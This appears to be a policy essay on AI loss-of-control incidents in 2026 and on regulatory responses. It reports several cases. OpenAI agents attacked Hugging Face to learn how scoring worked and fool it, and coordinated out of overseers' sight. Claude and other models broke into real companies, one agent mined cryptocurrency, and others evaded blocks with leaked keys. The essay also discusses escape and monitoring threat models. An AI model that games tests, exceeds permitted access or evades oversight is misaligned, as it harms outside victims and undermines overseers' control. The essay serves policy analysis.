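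The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had improvised. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

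The agents were trying to pass the test, but an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running the check they expected, and they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Persistence, a narrow goal and a mistaken belief were enough to produce this attack. It did not require a desire for power or freedom, which some people doubt an AI system would ever have.

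The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code at 41 points in Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after first getting in. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used a customer's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

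### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents messaging one another and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decide need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, make repairs and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
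| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion about a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and notes that a similar attack on a bank or hospital could have been worse. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Staff had seen agents misbehave three times before the attack, but those in charge of incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

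Hugging Face's defences were only part of the reason the attack ended. Most of the agents' runs had already been cut short early on 12 July, for a reason METR could not identify. At OpenAI, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code on 19 July that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the internal server. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family was shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

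### The limits of the outside investigation

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were adequate. The team could not run the research model. OpenAI could redact confidential material, but METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text indicates.

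The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the team traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The accounts of what agents were trying to do depend more on AI summaries, and METR found that these often presented the attackers' side uncritically.

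METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. Any invited investigator faces the same conflict, but inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in environments run by Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had left the connection open.

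Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used that access to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic announced the incidents, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

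Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures in how the models themselves behave. But it now thinks the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic reran the research model from points in its transcript, the model usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It is hard to know how far these rates apply to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

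The company also found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model worked alone and did not try to hide what it had done.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, again because of an error by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular calling it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it altered the victim's internal systems. A day earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately connected it to the internet.

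All these incidents happened during tests in which testers told a model to attack something and switched off its safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but developers repeat these tests thousands of times with each new model, including models more capable than any they have released.

### Rules that could have prevented the attack

OpenAI alone controlled the research model. No customer could use it, and the company could have stopped the test without outside help. American law could therefore have applied to everyone in a position to prevent the attack. The attack harmed companies that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and it could as easily have harmed a company in India or China. Hugging Face lost data before it shut the agents out, and other victims noticed nothing, so victims could not rely on stopping such an attack once it reached them. It had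 to be prevented inside the laboratory, and a coalition could require that of its members' laboratories without China's agreement.

Anthropic's review shows the value of incident reporting. Anthropic began it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three incidents by the following day, although the earliest dated from April. If it had found and reported that one in April, Meta could have checked its own work with the same contractor months earlier. A duty to report would have to cover near misses, such as agents reaching the internet without permission, as well as serious harm, because the incidents that gave OpenAI warning in May and June did little damage outside the company. A regulator might have misread those incidents as OpenAI's staff did, but it could at least have compared them with reports from other companies.

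Outside evaluators working inside the company might also have questioned the decision to let the June test continue. At present, such evaluators work on whatever terms each developer offers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That worry is reasonable for a public report, but an official inspector could see the evidence in confidence and act on it.

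But outside testing also caused some of these incidents, and Amodei's plan would require many more tests, by more organisations, of models with their safeguards off. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks anyone who tests its unreleased models in this condition to keep the environment off the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation, check that the task is possible, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it as it works. A coalition could require all its developers and their contractors to follow these practices.

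Rules on internal use matter most for a model like this one, which OpenAI never planned to release, because the government's main power in Amodei's plan is to block or reverse a release. A rule on internal use could require a company to have live monitoring in place before it starts thousands of agents, and to stop a test when agents leave their permitted limits. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal server in ways nobody had intended. Under such a rule, they would have had to stop the run.

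Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. If, pessimistically, monitoring added 20% to a company's entire computing bill, the earlier model of falling costs implies that the company would reach a given capability about two months later if costs fall threefold a year, and just over one month later if they fall sixfold. That delay would be a sacrifice for one company in a close race with another, which is a reason to require every company to monitor, but it would use up only part of a seven-month lead over China.

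### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Union already has some of these rules. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure (Nemko Digital). These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, days after the first disclosures (Soares, 2026).

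In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

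The companies may have a good defence. Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to stay sealed but reached real companies doesn't clearly fit either description. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

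The exemption's scope is also unclear for published models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that scientists who publish models alongside their papers may be liable despite the exemption. That argument does not help the Commission with a model that OpenAI has not released. The Commission may have an easier case with models that the companies also sell, such as Claude Opus 4.7, because they are already on the market.

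If the exemption covers these incidents, the Act's duties start too late to prevent a loss of control, which can happen before a model has customers. A coalition copying the Act would need to apply those duties as soon as a developer starts running a powerful model as an agent. Europe can press American companies to comply because they want European customers, so it has less leverage over a model they never offer for sale.

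### Whether the danger appears first within members' reach

Loss of control is in one respect easier for a coalition to address than misuse. The most capable systems appear first inside a few American companies, so the earliest danger arises where members' laws apply. Preventing this kind of accident means supervising a handful of developers, rather than hundreds of millions of users, some of them hidden abroad, and every copy of an open-weight model. The risk is also less likely to move elsewhere, since criminals blocked from one model can switch to another, but an agent that OpenAI keeps inside its test environment does not move to a Chinese laboratory instead.

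The companies' unreleased models strengthen the argument. Pondero AI, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic built a model stronger than Mythos 5 on one benchmark and had no plan to release it. In the same August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Epoch's average lag of seven months is between released models. To take invented figures, if American companies used their models internally for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, the lag between unreleased models would be ten months. If Chinese companies held their models longer than American companies did, the lag would be shorter than seven months.

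Members' lead over Chinese developers is temporary. Once Chinese developers run systems as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face, the same accident can happen in laboratories that members cannot inspect. They may soon have systems capable of causing the less sophisticated incidents. Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model, and Claude broke into its victims' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The argument based on members' lead is therefore stronger for accidents that only the most capable systems could cause, which are also the most likely to be catastrophic. Members can use the lead to learn how such accidents happen and publish their findings. Chinese developers could then adopt better test environments without joining the regime.

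The other condition is that members regulate themselves, and the United States has mostly not done so. According to Reuters, the Trump administration discussed a new cybersecurity testing framework with the leading companies in early August, but the framework was voluntary and exempted open-weight models. Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask about its safeguards and who had authorised it to reduce them, but neither inquiry set a standard for future tests.

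OpenAI responded by committing to pause some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026), and its largest training run of that kind was still on hold on 21 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Senior figures at both companies signed a letter asking the government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed (Fortune, 2026).

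These pauses came after the damage, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A developer gains from using a powerful model internally, while other people bear part of the harm if the model gets out, so the developer will tend to judge tests safe too readily. A government that believes it is in a race has the most to lose from slowing down the developers with the most dangerous systems. The United States could require incident reports, inspections and limits on internal use now, without China's agreement. If it does not, a coalition will do little to reduce this danger in the months when its members are best placed to do so.

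## Loss of control of systems built in China

A regime without China cannot inspect Chinese laboratories, and agents built or run by Chinese companies have also gone beyond their instructions. Three incidents, none of which did serious damage, became public between December 2025 and October 2026. They differ in who built the model, who ran it and whether a member's law could have applied.

| | ROME | Kimi K3 | Tencent's agents |
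| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who built the model | A team linked to Alibaba | Moonshot, a Chinese company | Unknown |
| Who was running it | The same team, in training | An American company, in a test | Tencent, in an evaluation |
| Who raised the alarm | Alibaba Cloud's security staff and systems | The American company | Independent researchers |
| Could members' law reach the operator? | No | Yes | No |

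### ROME

The first account came from the developers, a team linked to Alibaba. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training ROME, an agent that writes software and uses tools. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept returning across several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

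None of this was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. The team thinks the behaviour emerged as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The team then added examples of safe conduct to the training data. Few people outside the field noticed the report until March 2026, when Axios covered it in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

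ROME solved 57% of the problems on a standard test of software repair, well below the best models of the time, so members' lead in AI does not protect them from incidents of this kind. No member could have prevented this one, and none would have known about it if the team had not published.

### Kimi K3

Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, lost control of the open-weight model Kimi K3 while testing its hacking skills. The firm was using Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. K3 examined the network settings, found that it could reach some outside websites and looked up the answers on one of them. It did not attack anyone, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's interview with the firm in August.

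Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, conceded that the test environment had a hole but argued that K3's use of it showed a lack of guardrails that other advanced models have. 量子位's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute rejected the firm's account of the testing software, Inspect, as inaccurate and irresponsible. Frontier Security had used Inspect's default settings, although the institute tells users to configure it for their own tests. Singer's comparison is also weak, because American models had recently broken into real companies when testers left a connection open. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Chinese models are unusually reckless.

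Anyone can download the Chinese model K3, so an accident with it can begin in Boston or Berlin, where the laws of the regime's members apply to whoever is running it. A member of the regime could require every business that runs a powerful model as an agent to isolate it, monitor it and report escapes, regardless of who built it.

Such rules should work better against accidents than against misuse, because a business, unlike a criminal, does not want its model to do harm. The rules would still not reach careless hobbyists or anyone outside the coalition. They would also have to cover thousands of operators, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

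Members can also examine the model. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which did not require access to Moonshot's offices. But members can test an open-weight model this way only after its developer releases it, and they learn nothing about models that Chinese companies keep for internal use.

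### Tencent's agents

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents on Tencent's cloud tried thousands of times to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Their questions were trivial, such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors use. When Amap blocked them, they looked for ways around its protections. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) report in *We found a Chinese fleet* that some agents used, without permission, access keys that other developers had left exposed in public code, including one company's key and security code.

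Eicher and colleagues belong to Swarmchasers, a group that meets on the chat service Discord and searches the web for traces of stray agents. By early September the group said it had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On 4 October, while the Tencent agents were still running, the group published preliminary findings about them. It then exchanged messages with some of the agents, and one replied that it was running in a restricted Tencent environment.

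The full report appeared on 14 October. Two days later Tencent acknowledged that agents it used to evaluate other developers' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. According to the Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), this was apparently the first such admission by a major Chinese company. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that it was tightening access controls and monitoring. Most of the 2,818 recorded attempts had failed. The researchers found no sign that the agents had coordinated with one another, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

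Nobody outside Tencent knows which models were involved. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, which Eicher and colleagues think was probably a mistake. The incident therefore shows a weakness in how a Chinese company supervised agents, but it may reveal nothing about Chinese models. It also shows that outsiders can sometimes detect a loss of control in China without anyone's permission, provided the agents leave traces on public websites.

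### How much worse it could be

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke such behaviour. Reuters found no evidence that any agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American laboratories were seeing, in less capable systems.

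Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that Chinese incidents might not become public. Chinese companies face less public scrutiny than American ones, and fewer of their employees speak out. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

### The weakest-link argument

If an agent in a Chinese laboratory could copy itself to other computers, obtain what it needed to keep running and resist shutdown, it could spread to members' networks no matter how careful their own laboratories were. On this view, China's laboratories are like the lowest dike on Hirshleifer's island, and a coalition without China offers almost no protection.

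The argument's premises are that such a system could persist, that defenders' AI could not stop it, and that one failure anywhere would be enough.

Continuing to run after an escape is harder than escaping. A stored copy of a model does nothing until it runs, and the most capable models run on many specialised chips that somebody owns and can switch off. An escaped system would have to steal computing power or pay for it. Mining cryptocurrency is one way to raise money, though there is no evidence that ROME had a use for money. Persisting will get easier as developers learn to get the same ability from cheaper hardware. People can also help a system to persist by mistaking its activity for something else, as ROME's developers did when they first suspected an ordinary security problem.

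Defenders would start with some advantages. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, points out that a rogue system might have to scrounge for computing power, while defenders could give their own AI whole data centres. The defenders' AI might also be more capable. AsiaOne reports that officials from China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models.

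But a defending AI would need the freedom to enter and clean other people's computers without constant supervision. Vermeer doubts that an AI could have enough independence to win while remaining under human control. The defenders' lead also disappears if Chinese developers catch up, or if the escaped system is a stolen American one. Even a large lead may not be enough if attack is much easier than defence, since the rogue system needs only a few neglected networks to survive.

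Whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe depends largely on the answers to the first two questions. Several systems have already escaped from tests without causing one, so one failure is not enough at present. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten systems from a more capable generation escape around the world, each has a 50% chance of establishing itself, and defenders defeat 90% of those that do. Each escape then has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one escape ends in catastrophe is about 40%.

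| | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Ten escapes, defenders defeat 90% | 40% |
| Members prevent five of the ten | 23% |
| Ten escapes, defenders defeat 99% | 5% |

Members can therefore greatly reduce the risk even if Chinese laboratories change nothing. If instead each escape had a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, preventing five of the ten would make almost no difference. The weakest-link argument is right about systems that nobody could stop after they escaped, but it is much weaker for systems that defenders usually could stop.

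The Chinese government does not want to lose control of AI either, and it can order a Chinese data centre to shut down, which no coalition can do. In September Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, said that models escaping from tests showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China also published a safety framework that month, which raises the question of whether AI's self-accelerating progress could exceed human control. The argument also tends to assume that Beijing would stand by. These statements give little support to that assumption, though they do not prove that Chinese laboratories are careful.

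### What members can do from outside

Members can first make their own networks harder to break into, much as they would against criminals. This defence fails once a system finds new flaws faster than people can repair them, or learns to talk employees into letting it in. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the latter, it recommends investing immediately in resilience, to restrict what an AI could attack. Members would have to make this investment before they knew whether they would need it.

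They can also deny an escaped system a place to run. American companies operate the world's largest cloud services, so a coalition could require them to verify customers, look for unusual use of advanced chips and cut off suspicious accounts. ROME shows that a cloud provider can notice what a developer has missed. These measures would work well against a system that needs hundreds of chips in one place and has no convincing identity, but less well against one that used stolen accounts, paid people to rent servers for it or spread itself over many small machines. A system could also rent servers from companies outside the coalition.

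*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It recommends that governments share information and track computing power. It also notes that nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which a coalition could do now.

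Shared warnings help as long as the system behaves recognisably. Swarmchasers found stray agents by searching for the odd names and phrases they reused, and members' cloud companies could exchange such patterns within minutes. A more capable system might vary its behaviour or imitate a human attacker. Governments would then struggle to tell whose system it was, or whether a person was directing it. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. If the agents came from a Chinese laboratory, American officials could mistake an accident for an attack by the Chinese government.

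### Last resorts

Vermeer examines three ways the United States could respond, alone and at short notice, to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and threatened human survival or the American government. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings might still shield much of the equipment. The explosions could also cause power grids to collapse, and other nuclear states could mistake them for a first strike.

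A second option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the central servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so a coalition of democracies could plausibly switch off all the servers without China. Most name lookups would fail after about a day. But the system exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. The shutdown would probably disrupt hospitals, banks and the officials hunting the AI more than the AI itself. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are far too many to cut, including private cables and satellite links.

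The third option is to release specialised AI that competes with the rogue system for computing power or finds and deletes it. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative, and it could create a second system that people cannot control.

These options are so poor partly because Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre. These would do far less damage and work best in the first hours, before the system had spread. If the data centre is in China, only people in China can take them safely. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus mainly on prevention. A coalition could make such plans among its members, but if a system escaped in China, the most useful partner would be the Chinese government.

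### The US and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have started to set up a way to discuss such an emergency. China announced a dialogue on AI as an outcome of the presidents' May 2026 summit in Beijing, though the United States did not at first issue its own statement. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

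Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's later column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find this in any written statement. An agreement on military decisions would also not address an agent that escapes from a civilian laboratory.

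Thorbecke doubts that the incident channel will work in a crisis. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its counterparts on a crisis line, and Beijing declined the call. An incident channel is also used only after something has gone wrong, so Thorbecke would rather see companies and researchers exchange safety information directly.

Even if both governments want to talk, they might not know which officials should do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, argues that in both countries the people who understand frontier models are not the ones with authority. CAISI tests models but cannot stop a release, and in April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.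 The earlier talks in Geneva relied on generalist diplomats and officials and did not continue after the American president changed. Asia Society expects a channel but no lasting process unless both countries have experts who stay in post and have authority to act.

### What notice can replace

If rivals notified each other of incidents, members could still get part of what they would gain from China's membership. If an escaped system doubled its copies every 12 hours, a warning three days earlier would let defenders start when there were one sixty-fourth as many. A message from Beijing that an attack was an accident could also prevent a military response. In the earlier model, such notifications raise *d*, the share of harm that defence stops, but do not change *O*, the expected harm from outsiders' systems. Membership would lower *O* through tests and inspections before a system escaped.

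Sharing reports of near misses could also lower *O*. The ROME team published one that any developer can learn from, and American companies have published their own. Sharing them requires no treaty, and a government would have to reveal much less than it would in an inspection.

A government has reasons to keep quiet about a loss of control, because a report may embarrass it, reveal how advanced its laboratories are or invite new export controls. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told the world nothing until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months it had joined its rivals in adopting a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. Tencent's admission also followed detection by outsiders. If members of the regime watch for stray agents themselves, China is therefore more likely to give notice, because a government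 gains less from silence when it expects others to find out.

A government also cannot pass on incidents that its companies have not reported to it or, as with OpenAI in July, have not yet noticed. The incident channel will carry few early warnings unless each government requires its developers to monitor their agents and report escapes to it. Each could do this without joining the other's regime.

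## Slowing or halting AI development without China

Developers can learn from one another's accidents, but this takes time, and AI companies keep making their models more capable in the meantime. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One comment beside the statement goes further, saying the idea works "only if it is done internationally".

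Amodei would start with companies in democracies and seek an agreement with China later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants the United States and China to jointly lead a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

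*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI progress has been much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

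His plan has three steps, which could overlap. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as Anthropic has promised to do. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support because some such agreements would be legally difficult. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

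*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law to put much of this into effect. Its most specific limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve later ones. The government could also block a dangerous model's training or internal use, as well as its release, so the law would cover models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Companies would otherwise continue developing AI. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

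The evaluators would check that companies follow the rules, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The November proposals partly meet this objection by adding a regulator that can block a model. But the proposals are not law, and President Trump's first response to the September essay was that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei says the White House has since recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedding evaluators.

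China would face tighter restrictions in the meantime. Amodei wants the United States to deny it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He expects these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). In November he endorsed three bills on chips. He also argued that America's lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

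### The institute's plan to halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could still use existing models.

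Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable system with the same number of operations, so a limit on training alone would weaken every year. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The halt would last until researchers had solved the main problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), which might take decades.

Verification relies on tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones and few companies make them. Intelligence services and police in member countries would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. The coalition would gather those chips in monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory, and check whether each facility was running old models or training new ones. Research is harder to monitor because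 it can consist of a few people thinking, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers there. The United States and China would each be free to verify the other's compliance by its own means.

The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined. It could impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused and cut off their supply of chips, and it would disrupt their work on superintelligence if nothing else stopped it. Scher and colleagues think this pressure would succeed because it would come from both superpowers. They concede that the plan gives up America's lead and many benefits of AI, could expose secrets to inspectors, and lacks political support.

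The two plans differ most on how much time safety research needs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is closer to MIRI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require China's participation. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than that lead, since Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. His plan therefore also needs either an agreement with China or controls that slow China down.

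### How a slowdown spends the lead

Suppose members are eight months ahead of the nearest outsider, which keeps working at its usual pace. If they delay a dangerous system by six months, they will still be two months ahead. If they delay it by 12 months, the outsider will build one four months before they do.

Controls on chips can change that pace. Let *T* be the months of work that members still have to do before they reach the danger, *L* their lead and *D* the delay. Let *p* be the outsider's pace as a fraction of its usual one. Members arrive after *T* + *D* months and the outsider after (*T* + *L*)/*p* months, so the lead that remains is:

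(*T* + *L*)/*p* − (*T* + *D*)

The table uses an invented lead of eight months.

| Members' delay | Outsider's pace | Lead left if the danger is 4 months' work away | Lead left if it is 12 months' work away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Usual | 8 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | Usual | 2 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | Usual | 4 months behind | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | Three quarters | None | 2.7 months |
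| 12 months | Half | 8 months | 16 months |

Controls protect the lead better when the danger is further off, because they have longer to work. Amodei fears a dangerous swarm within six to 12 months but expects the controls to widen the lead over three to five years, so the danger could arrive before they have had their full effect. The controls might protect a slowdown in 2029 much better than one in 2027.

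A slowdown may also directly slow outsiders that depend on copying members' models. If half of the members' delay passes on to the outsider, a 12-month delay shortens the members' lead by only six months. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, while China's commerce ministry calls distillation a normal technical practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The more accurate the American accusation is, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. But Chinese companies might hire researchers whose American projects had stopped, or Beijing might spend more because it saw a chance to overtake the United States.

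### Six weeks that bought a few days

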